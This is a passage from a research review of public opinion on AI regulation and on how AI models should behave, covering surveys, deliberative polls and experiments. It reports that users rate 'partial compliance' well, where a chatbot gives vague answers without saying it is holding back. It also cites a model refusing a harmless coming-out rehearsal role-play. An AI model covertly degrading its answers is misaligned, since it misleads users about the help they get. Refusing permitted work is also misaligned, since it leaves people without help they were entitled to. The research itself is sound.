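The treaty would require a human to decide whether a weapon fires, and a United Nations agency would inspect countries' weapons systems. In 2025, 81% of respondents found one argument for the treaty convincing, and 74% found the other convincing. On the opposing side, 60% found the argument that AI weapons could be more accurate than soldiers convincing, and 64% were convinced by the argument that existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons.

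The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the fall from 81% to 74% as a small decline. The fall is about twice the combined margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A change in the sample is a better explanation. The 2024 survey covered 3,610 registered voters, while the 2025 survey covered all adults and recruited them from different online panels. The later sample also seems to have followed AI less closely, since the share who had heard nothing at all about recent developments rose from 4% to 9% even though AI was in the news far more.

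The difference in samples probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If a quarter of adults are not registered to vote and no registered voter changed their mind, support among the unregistered would have to be as low as 53% to bring the total down to 74%. Hardly any group in the 2025 survey was close to that. Even independents, who were among the least enthusiastic, supported the treaty by 63% to 36%. Some real fall in support seems likely, but measuring it would take a repeat survey of registered voters.

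### A weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, measures opinion before and after people are briefed on an issue and discuss it. Organisers poll a cross-section of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small groups. Each group discusses the proposals and agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Then everyone answers the original poll questions again.

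The largest such exercise on the behaviour of AI models took place over a weekend in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports on 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who met by video to discuss 38 proposals about chatbots. The proposals addressed questions such as whether a chatbot should be predictable or edgy, and whether it should use a person's past conversations. Meta, which makes chatbots, organised the exercise with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team.

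Participants were somewhat more favourable to AI afterwards. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States, from 56% to 61% in Germany, from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 78% to 82% in Brazil. Yet they also became more likely to agree with a criticism of it, that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

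The discussions may not explain all of the improvement in opinion. Between the two surveys, the share of American participants who said they had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71%, and it rose in the other three countries too. Some people apparently tried a chatbot, which could improve their opinion of AI without any debate. Others may have realised from the briefing that something they already used was a chatbot.

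The organisers also surveyed a control group of 1,108 people twice without inviting them to the discussions. People in both groups had said they were interested, which makes the comparison fairer. But 74% of the control group completed the second survey, while only 39% of those invited to the discussions took part. The people who chose to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may also have been unusually willing to change their minds.

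Chang and colleagues seem too confident in calling the participants highly representative and the results generalisable to each country. The polling company YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people from its opt-in panels to find these 1,545, so fewer than one in ten took part. Weighting can correct for too many graduates or too few women, but it can't correct the sample if the people who took part were more curious than those who didn't.

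Later deliberative polls have turned to regulation and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Even a perfect random sample of 202 people would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so only large shifts would stand out.

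A month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents in a forum supported by Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but were more open to it if the user had to approve the final step. An offer of safeguards similarly reduced American voters' support for a ban on local data centres.

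### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, and far more people now talk to a chatbot about politics than will ever take part in such a poll. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether chatbot conversations move opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls do.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half came from the Meta forum, and the rest were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and gave each a set of related proposals to rate from 0 to 10. Three-quarters of the participants then discussed their proposals with one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The others talked to a model about travel. Afterwards, everyone rated the proposals again.

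The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Their ratings moved by an average of 1.3 points on the chatbot proposals and 0.9 on the others. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include people who would have given a slightly different rating the second time anyway.

Comparing the proposals is more informative. For each one, Hewitt and colleagues calculated how much average support changed in the deliberative poll and after the chats. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the chats too, and the link was statistically significant (p = 0.01 for the chatbot proposals and 0.02 for the others). There was no detectable link among people who had talked about travel.

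This suggests that much of the opinion change in a deliberative poll comes from hearing arguments and information, which a person can get alone by chatting with a language model. Meeting other people also seems to bring the parties closer together. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on the 10-point scale, but after the chats it was essentially unchanged. People's ratings also spread slightly further apart, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the polls and chats differed because language models are more likely to flatter people than a stranger from the other party is, but they did not test this.

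Hewitt and colleagues regard the similar direction of the shifts as a sign that the models' influence is broadly healthy. This reasoning assumes that deliberative polls are a good standard. If a poll's briefing materials and a model both left out the same important objection, the two would match and both would mislead. Hewitt and colleagues accept that no briefing can be free of bias, and they warn that old polls go out of date, which is a particular problem for the chatbot proposals people discussed in 2023. A match in direction also doesn't show whether people were persuaded by good reasons or by a confident tone.

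### Sending an AI representative

Another way to make deliberation cheaper is to have software do it. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 746 Americans helped to set budgets for AI safety. The researchers asked them to divide an entire budget among four priorities. For AI in biological research, these were holding developers accountable for bioweapons, giving scientists more freedom, funding new treatments and restricting the technology tightly.

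Each person went through three processes in random order:

- In direct discussion, the person debated the budget in writing with four AI agents that played members of the public.
- With a representative, an AI agent interviewed the person and then argued on their behalf in a discussion with other agents.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the person, considered four simulated interviews as well, and wrote the budget by itself.

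So even "direct discussion" involved no other humans, and the experiment can't show what a real group would have done.

People stated their own preferred budget before and after each process. Their preferences changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points in direct discussion and 13.9 with a representative. They also changed with the single AI, but by less than in direct discussion. A 15-point change would mean, for example, that someone moved 15% of the budget from restrictions to new treatments.

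Most of that movement may have little to do with deliberation. Few people have a settled view on how to split such a budget, and many would probably give different numbers if asked twice in an hour with nothing in between. Anthis and colleagues had no comparison group that was asked twice in this way. The 1.5-point difference between direct discussion and a representative is better evidence because the same people did both. It suggests that taking part changes minds slightly more than being represented.

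Participants were also most satisfied with direct discussion, rating it 7.6 on a 10-point scale, compared with 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. They rated direct discussion and the representative about equally fair. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled", and another struggled to keep up with the AI agents in direct discussion.

When an AI agent represents someone in a discussion, that person is not there to hear the other side and reconsider, so it is hard to call the resulting bargain between agents a considered opinion. In nearly 6,000 further discussions with simulated people only, agents won budgets closer to their person's wishes when instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. If everyone learned this, the result might depend on who gave the pushiest instructions. Of the human participants, 80% were at least moderately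 worried about that kind of manipulation.

### An audience that chose to come

The Harvard audience's median risk estimate rose from 50% to 70% at an event in March 2026, where 89 people answered the survey both before and after. The event was more balanced than a speech but less balanced than a deliberative poll. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

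The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move by a whole range. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote themselves, 61% of the 89 people chose the same range both times, 33% moved up and 7% moved down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

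The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about human extinction, so people who thought the idea absurd probably did not come. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the risk from AI was 50%, assuming unimpeded development. AI researchers had given 5% in 2023 in answer to a similar question that did not include that assumption. About 180 people attended, but half of them are missing from the before-and-after comparison, including 40 who answered only the first survey. If people who were unconvinced by the talk were more likely to skip the second survey, the real shift was smaller than the measured one.

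Among the 15 people in the room who had heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points and nobody's fell, whereas none of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down. This does not necessarily mean that the general public would move further than the audience did. Newcomers who go to hear Soares speak are already curious about the argument, and may be much easier to convince than people who have heard equally little but would not choose to attend.

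## Who supports regulation and why

Most Democrats and most Republicans say the government has done too little to regulate AI, and so do most people who use AI often and most who never use it. The size of the majority varies by group. Fear and distrust of AI predict support for restrictions much better than age, sex or education do. Party matters a lot on some questions and hardly at all on others.

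Nearly all of this evidence compares different people at a single moment, so it can show that frightened people are more likely to favour a ban, but not that fear makes them favour one.

### Age, sex and education

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted from May to July 2023. The survey measured support for two kinds of restriction on scales from 1 to 7. One scale covered slowing AI development through regulation or public campaigns. The other covered banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI.

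Women scored roughly half a point higher than men on both scales. Older people scored slightly higher than younger ones, and education made no detectable difference. Together with income, race, political orientation and exposure to AI, these characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 6% of the variation in support for bans.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), which surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024, also found a difference between men and women. Women's support for further AI development was 0.36 points lower than men's on a 7-point scale, after adjusting for education, religiosity, use of AI and several beliefs about science.

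Age is less consistently related to attitudes. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) found that in spring 2021 older Americans were more hesitant about using AI but also less supportive of government regulation of it. By March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic age group about AI and jobs, so the assumption that worry about AI rises with age probably rests on old surveys.

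### Using AI, knowing about it and liking it

People who use AI like it more. In the survey by Palm and colleagues, users of tools such as ChatGPT supported further development by 0.86 points more than non-users, more than twice the gap between men and women. But someone can want AI to develop further and also want it regulated.

People who don't use AI are modestly more likely than users to want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 71% of people who never used AI said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 63% of the heaviest users. If each group had about 400 people, a gap of 6 or 7 points could arise by chance, so this 8-point gap is barely large enough to suggest a real difference.

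Using AI also doesn't seem to teach people much about it. In a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026, Rutgers found that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI. But on a knowledge test, daily users averaged 49% correct, compared with 48% for all adults. Asking people how well they understand AI therefore measures their confidence more than their knowledge.

The best evidence that liking AI and wanting rules for it are separate attitudes comes from a 2021 survey, conducted before ChatGPT was released. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students, most of them working in technical fields, who had just finished a graduate course on AI at Georgia Tech. They asked both groups whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government.

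On a 5-point scale, the students' support for the use of AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's, but their support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points. Among the public, people who expected more benefit from AI were much more supportive of its use, but this expectation was only weakly related to whether they wanted the government to regulate it.

The values people brought with them were more informative. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured four:

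- individualism, the belief that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society
- egalitarianism, a preference for more equality between groups
- a general aversion to risk
- scepticism about technology, for example agreeing that it "has become dangerous and unmanageable"

The full statistical model explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation. It explained only 8% without the links from these values, but still 19% without the links from perceived benefit to support. The model assumes that values shape opinions about AI and not the reverse. That is reasonable for individualism but less so for scepticism about technology, which someone might well acquire by reading about AI.

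These results are partly dated. Respondents had just read a definition of AI that mentioned spam filters, factories and the diagnosis of skin cancer, and few of them can have used a good chatbot by then.

More than 73% of the 2,122 adults in a 2026 Johns Hopkins University survey wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. This held across party lines and among the people who viewed AI most positively, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). AI enthusiasts can easily support this right because, unlike a slowdown or a ban, it takes nothing away from anyone who prefers to deal with AI.

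### Danger and trust

In the AIMS survey, people's opinions of AI were strongly related to their support for slowdowns and bans. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived danger with four statements, such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and also measured trust in governments, AI companies, and AI technologies such as chatbots and robots.

Expressing each influence in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, makes the influences comparable. A coefficient of 0.49 for perceived danger means that someone one standard deviation more fearful than average (1.6 points on the 7-point scale) would be about half a standard deviation more supportive of a slowdown (0.8 points). The calculation compares people who are alike in the other measured respects.

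| Higher score on | Slowdown, ignoring danger | Slowdown, all factors | Bans, ignoring danger | Bans, all factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | no clear link |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived danger | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

Demographic characteristics alone explained 8% of the variation in support for a slowdown. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 28%, and adding perceived danger raised it to 46%. The coefficients for trust shrank once perceived danger was included, so people who distrust AI companies may want restrictions partly because they think the companies' products are dangerous.

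The link between fear of AI and support for bans is probably somewhat weaker than it looks. Agreeing with any of the four statements about danger counted as fear, and agreeing with any of the three about bans counted as support, so people who tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence bias) would score higher on both. One of the three statements about a slowdown was reversed, which should reduce this problem, and the coefficient for support for a slowdown is indeed lower.

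Trust in governments predicted more support for a slowdown only when trust in AI companies and in AI itself was held constant. On its own, it went with *less* support (a correlation of −0.28). People who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies and AI, and so saw less need for restrictions.

Two of the three questions behind the government score also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is different from trust. When Bullock and colleagues used only the trust question, the coefficient for support for a slowdown fell from 0.23 to 0.09. The belief that regulation can work may therefore matter more than trust in regulators, which would help explain why many Americans distrust their government but still want it to act.

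### Fear and ideology in Germany

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), a German study, at first seems to contradict the American one. It used a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, in which about 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. The study fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each answer to the few others that directly predict it. If arrows run from A to B and from B to C, A can affect C through B.

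In one network analysis, fear that AI will become uncontrollable strongly predicted whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were strict enough. That opinion predicted whether they wanted legal requirements at all.

| Opinion of the EU's rules | Share of people | Want legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 32% | 93% |
| Appropriate | 49% | 92% |
| Too strict | 11% | 73% |
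| Don't know | 8% | 88% |

Fear of losing control mostly shifted people from rating regulation "appropriate" to rating it "not strict enough", and people who gave these two answers were almost equally likely to want legal requirements. Combining the published rates gives about 91% support for legal requirements among people who strongly feared losing control and about 88% among those who strongly rejected that fear. The difference is small because supporting legal requirements commits a person to very little. Someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless can still want a few laws about it, but is unlikely to want to ban it.

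Cremaschi and colleagues conclude that opinions of the EU's rules "largely mediated" support for regulation, in contrast to models in which ideology affects support directly. Their results don't support this. If these opinions carried the effect of ideology, they would differ between left-wing and right-wing voters, but voting intention explained 0.0% of the variation in them. Their model also linked voting intention directly to support for legal requirements, which was 94% among left-wing voters, 88% among right-wing voters and 84% among everyone else, including people who didn't intend to vote.

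The study's headline figure is also easy to misread. Cremaschi and colleagues report that opinions of the EU's rules explained 33% of the variance in support, but applying their formula to the rates in the table gives only about 4.5%. The 33% appears to be a share of only the variation that the network could predict, which was small because nine in ten people gave the same answer.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

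All the results so far come from asking each person once. A panel study, which asks the same people repeatedly, can separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person, which a single survey mixes together. Suppose two people rate their trust in AI companies and their support for a ban from 1 to 7 once a year for three years (the numbers are invented).

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
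|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's trust in AI companies | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Anna's support for a ban | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben's trust in AI companies | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben's support for a ban | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In each year, Ben's trust in the companies is 3 points higher than Anna's, and his support for a ban is 3 points lower. A survey in a single year would find a strong link between trust and opposition to a ban. But both came to trust the companies more over the three years, and neither changed their mind about the ban.

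Researchers separate the two patterns by splitting each person's trust into their own average and that year's departure from it:

support = constant + B × (average trust) + W × (this year's trust − average trust) + noise

The between-person effect, B, is −1 here, because people with 3 points more trust show 3 points less support. The within-person effect, W, is 0.

The within-person effect is better evidence of a cause because it compares people with themselves over time. Anna's upbringing and sex are the same every year, so they can't explain why her answers change. But other things, such as her job, can change at the same time as her trust. Even a clear within-person effect doesn't show whether her trust changed her opinion of AI or the other way around.

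For *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (2025), researchers in Finland applied this method to people surveyed four times between 2021 and 2024. Participants gave their views on AI in 12 areas, including medicine, defence, job recruitment and dating. The researchers tested whether people's experience of three psychological needs with technology predicted these views. The needs were relatedness (feeling connected), autonomy (feeling in control of one's choices) and competence.

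In the Finnish study, only relatedness was consistently linked to attitudes toward AI. People who generally felt more connected when using technology were more positive about AI, and the same person was more positive in years when that feeling was stronger than usual. Autonomy showed both patterns only in some areas, and competence showed neither. The competence result is a reason for caution about the many surveys in which people who are skilled with technology view AI more positively, although the Finnish study did not find that link between people either.

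*Interactions With Smart Machines* (Cvetkovic, 2025) reports 1,226 participants in the first wave and 653 in the last, so nearly half dropped out. If people who lost interest in technology were more likely to leave, the results describe those who stayed interested.

In a larger panel study, *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries in three waves. People with consistently higher political trust, especially in the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. This is a difference between people. The conference abstract reports no effect within the same person over time, so it is not evidence that someone who comes to trust the EU more will become more positive about AI.

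Both panels cover attitudes to AI and its uses, but neither tests whether a change in someone's fear of AI or trust in companies makes them want more regulation. Many people took part in both of Annenberg's 2026 surveys, so Annenberg could check whether those who became more pessimistic about AI between the two also became more likely to say the government had done too little.

Until someone does this, experiments are the best guide, and they suggest that the link between fear and support for regulation in ordinary surveys overstates the effect of fear. In the American experiment of May 2024, the article about AI's risks raised the importance people gave to regulation by only about a quarter of a point for each point it added to their pessimism. In the AIMS survey, people who were one point more fearful were nearly half a point more supportive of a slowdown. The comparison is rough because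 the questions were different.

### Why party matters on some questions

Republicans and Democrats worry equally about AI in general, but they differ more over its effect on their own jobs and over what the government should do.

| Question | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
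| Support formal review of the most advanced models before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Worried about losing work to AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–Mar 2026 | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The figures on formal review come from the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* (2026), which also reports 63% support among independents, about the same as among Republicans.

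The word "government" is one reason for the wider gaps. In 2021, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked whether the government should regulate AI, and conservatives were less supportive than liberals even though they were warier of AI. In AIMS, two of the three statements about a slowdown mentioned government regulation, and political orientation made no difference. The statements about bans didn't mention government, and conservatives supported those slightly more than liberals did. A conservative may dislike both AI and regulators, and the wording affects which dislike has more influence on their answer.

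Another reason is which party holds power. In 2026, saying that the government has done too little also means criticising Donald Trump's administration, which Democrats are probably more willing to do than Republicans. People can answer the question about reviewing new models without judging the administration's record, and the partisan gap on that question is about half as wide. If this explanation is right, the gap on whether the government has done too little should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president. Party loyalty might also explain some of the gap on jobs, if people feel more secure about the economy when their own party is in power.

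Party differences are also larger when an AI policy resembles an older dispute. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports on surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of nearly every policy listed. The party gap was by far the largest for subsidies to workers whose wages fall (a coefficient of 0.64), and about half that size for regulation to make AI safe, robust and fair (0.31). The parties argued about wage subsidies long before AI, so officials could answer that question largely from views they already held.

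*How new issues become polarized*, a study of American legislators, found broad support in both parties for early AI policies, even for the more controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this to the newness of AI policy, which had no settled coalitions or established party positions for legislators to follow. It also identifies four things that could divide the parties: rival definitions of the problem, disagreement over policy tools, the interest groups that get involved, and the existing policy area to which politicians assign AI. For instance, if AI became mainly a question of discrimination, the parties would probably divide over it as they already do over discrimination.

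### What a party leader's endorsement might do

Many voters take their position on an unfamiliar policy from a politician they trust, which political scientists call following a party cue. Such cues could strongly affect opinions of the more technical proposals for regulating AI. Researchers could measure this effect by describing the same bill to everyone, then telling one randomly chosen group that Trump supports it, another that leading Democrats do, and a third nothing about who supports it. A brief search found no experiment of this kind on AI policy, although one may well exist.

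*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) offers the closest evidence on whether voters would accept an AI moratorium because a leader asked them to, though it doesn't test this directly. In its experiment, some people read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones. The aim was to see whether people would discount the information, and so judge AI more leniently, when their own party was to blame. One question was about a moratorium on powerful AI. Among 1,477 respondents who strongly preferred Republicans to Democrats, 41% agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being.

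The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. The three men said different things, so voters may have been responding to the content of the statements rather than to the speakers.

The same survey suggests that Republican leaders haven't yet persuaded their voters. The leaders have tried to block state AI laws, but Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and hold them liable for harm. They also said they would oppose Republican candidates who wanted to speed up AI. Few of them may vote that way, since AI is still a low priority for most voters. They might also be easier to persuade than these answers suggest if a leader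 made the issue a test of loyalty.

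## How people judge the behaviour of AI models

Politicians give people less guidance on how a chatbot should behave than on an AI bill, but many people have used a chatbot and know what annoys them. Some researchers have asked people to describe the behaviour they want, while others have asked them to judge particular answers. The behaviour people say they want differs in several ways from what they prefer when judging answers, which matters because AI companies train their models partly on judgements of this kind.

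### Wishes in people's own words

For PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, 1,500 people from 75 countries imagined they were instructing an AI model and wrote two to five sentences about what it should and shouldn't do. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the replies by the values they mentioned.

| Trait | Asked for it | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | 0% |
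| Friendliness and care | 23% | under 1% |
| Usefulness | 22% | 0% |
| Politeness | 22% | under 1% |
| Keeping people safe | 21% | 0% |
| Sounding human | 9% | 5% |
| Guardrails (limits on what the model will say or do) | 7% | 3% |
| Influencing users' opinions | 1% | 18% |

The replies averaged only 40 words, so people had room for little more than the considerations that came to mind first, and they may have left out whatever they took for granted. Hardly anyone would say no if a pollster asked directly whether AI models should tell the truth, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of these people don't mind an AI model making things up.

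People also meant different things by truth. Most wanted "facts" or accuracy. Some wanted the model to set out every side and let them decide, and others wanted it to rely on experts and cite its sources. A few wanted to hear unpopular truths without "political correctness". On a subject where most experts agree, some of these people would be pleased with a model that followed the experts, while others would see its answers as censorship.

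The trait that people rejected most often was influencing users. Some who rejected it didn't want a model to push them towards a decision. Others didn't want it to be biased, but they disagreed about which biases AI models have. One objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another to a "woke/liberal" one.

People also disagreed about how human a model should seem. One respondent wanted "a false compassion" even though AI has no feelings, while another found humanlike AI "very creepy". Many wanted guardrails against harmful content, but one respondent had wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, and the model refused to play the parent.

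The percentages are inexact because they depend on who classified the replies. When a second person independently classified a tenth of them, the two readers' agreement scored 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Truthfulness leads by so much that it would probably still rank first with a different reader, but the order of the next four traits could easily change.

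### Public input into the companies' rules

AI companies write documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it contains hard rules, which users can't override, and defaults, which they can. A user who asks the model to insult her should generally get insults, because politeness is only a default, but the model should never help anyone make a bomb. Many PRISM respondents made a similar distinction. One wrote that a model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

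Anthropic had earlier asked the public to help write such a document. Its staff had written the principles for its Claude models, and it wanted to see what people outside the company would choose. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it ran an online deliberation among a representative sample of American adults and turned their input into a "constitution". *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes and did equally well on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. These tests don't measure whether the participants would have liked its answers.

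*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers. These credits do not make clear whether the public's version influenced the later document.

By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed both model behaviour and proposed rules. In a further exercise, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries judged answers without reading the rules. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects. In one example from *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

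For each prompt, people ranked four answers and explained their choice. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the best reply, and the fourth was an ordinary response from its model GPT-4o. To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its reasoning models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the document's rules.

People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated this figure. If it counted pairs of answers, 80% would mean agreement on nearly five of the six possible pairs, compared with the three expected by chance.

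That figure is high, but the Model Spec may not account for all of it. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model's earlier training had included data on human preferences, so it might have ranked the answers much as people do without any rules. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers again without the Model Spec.

Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. People disagreed with the rules most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

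OpenAI then looked for changes that would reduce these disagreements. A reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether the wording brought the rankings closer to the public's. Separately, a researcher read people's rankings and comments and drafted changes by hand. The researcher realised, as the automated method had not, that people would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

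OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of the exercise, reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new version mostly clarified this rule by explicitly allowing content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns.

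OpenAI did not adopt two more permissive proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already planned to allow this eventually, but only after doing more research and building safeguards. LLMBase, a website about language models, gives the same account of both decisions and adds that people may not fully consider safety during a brief ranking exercise.

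The participants were therefore advisers, and OpenAI's staff made the decisions. The participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have thought the proposals reflected their views.

### How a model says no

How a model refuses a request makes a large difference to how people feel about it. In an experiment for *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans each ask chatbots eight questions. The questions sounded innocent, but the researchers gave each participant a harmless or harmful reason for asking. For example, someone who asked how to make fire without matches might be playing a camper, or a criminal who wanted to burn evidence.

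The chatbot gave one of five kinds of response, which the researchers had generated in advance:

- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with a reason
- redirection, which declines the request but offers related information
- partial compliance, which sounds cooperative but stays vague and never mentions that it is holding anything back
- full compliance

Half of the participants got full answers when their motive was harmless and some kind of refusal when it was harmful. The other half got the reverse. Participants rated each response from 1 to 7 on ten questions, including how appropriate it was "from an ethical standpoint".

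Zheng and colleagues report their results as η² (eta squared), the share of the total variation in ratings that is associated with one factor. Suppose two people who got a refusal rated it 2 and 4, and two who got a full answer rated it 4 and 6. The overall average is 4, and the squared distances of the ratings from it add up to 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. If we replace each rating with its group's average (3 for refusals, 5 for full answers), the squared distances add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so η² is 4/8, or 0.5.

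η² = variation between the group averages ÷ total variation = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5

In this example, the kind of response accounts for half of the variation, and differences between people who got the same kind account for the rest.

In the experiment, the kind of response explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness (η² = 0.219), while the participant's motive explained about 0.04% (η² = 0.0004). Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour strongly shapes what people believe it should do. But participants were rating how appropriate the response was, and whether the chatbot should have complied was a separate question.

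The tiny figure for motive is also easy to misread. Motive did affect the ratings, as shown by the average rating for each combination of response and motive, which can be calculated by adding up the published regression coefficients.

| Response | Appropriate, if motive harmless | Appropriate, if motive harmful | Satisfaction, both motives | Transparency, both motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
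| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Flat refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

When people had a harmful motive, they rated a flat refusal one point more appropriate and a full answer 0.3 points less appropriate. Half of the responses were full answers, so these opposite effects almost cancelled out. A harmful motive raised ratings by 0.07 points on average, and the η² of 0.0004 reflects only this average.

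Zheng and colleagues also write that people reacted more negatively to refusals when their motive was harmful, but they seem to have read some of the coefficients without adding the others. For three of the four kinds of refusal, people with a harmful motive were more satisfied and more likely to find the refusal appropriate. People were about equally satisfied with partial compliance whatever their motive.

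People preferred a full answer even when they were playing a villain, but the questions were mild. They included how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are, and a full answer to either would help a swindler very little. The questions also didn't reveal the motive, so participants may reasonably have thought that a chatbot should answer them. The result doesn't show whether people want models to answer openly dangerous requests.

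Users liked partial compliance, in which the model replies vaguely, more than any other way of refusing. It lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points compared with a full answer, while a flat refusal lowered it by 3.5. A vague reply gives users something without accusing them of anything. Zheng and colleagues compare it to the way people are vague with one another to avoid giving offence.

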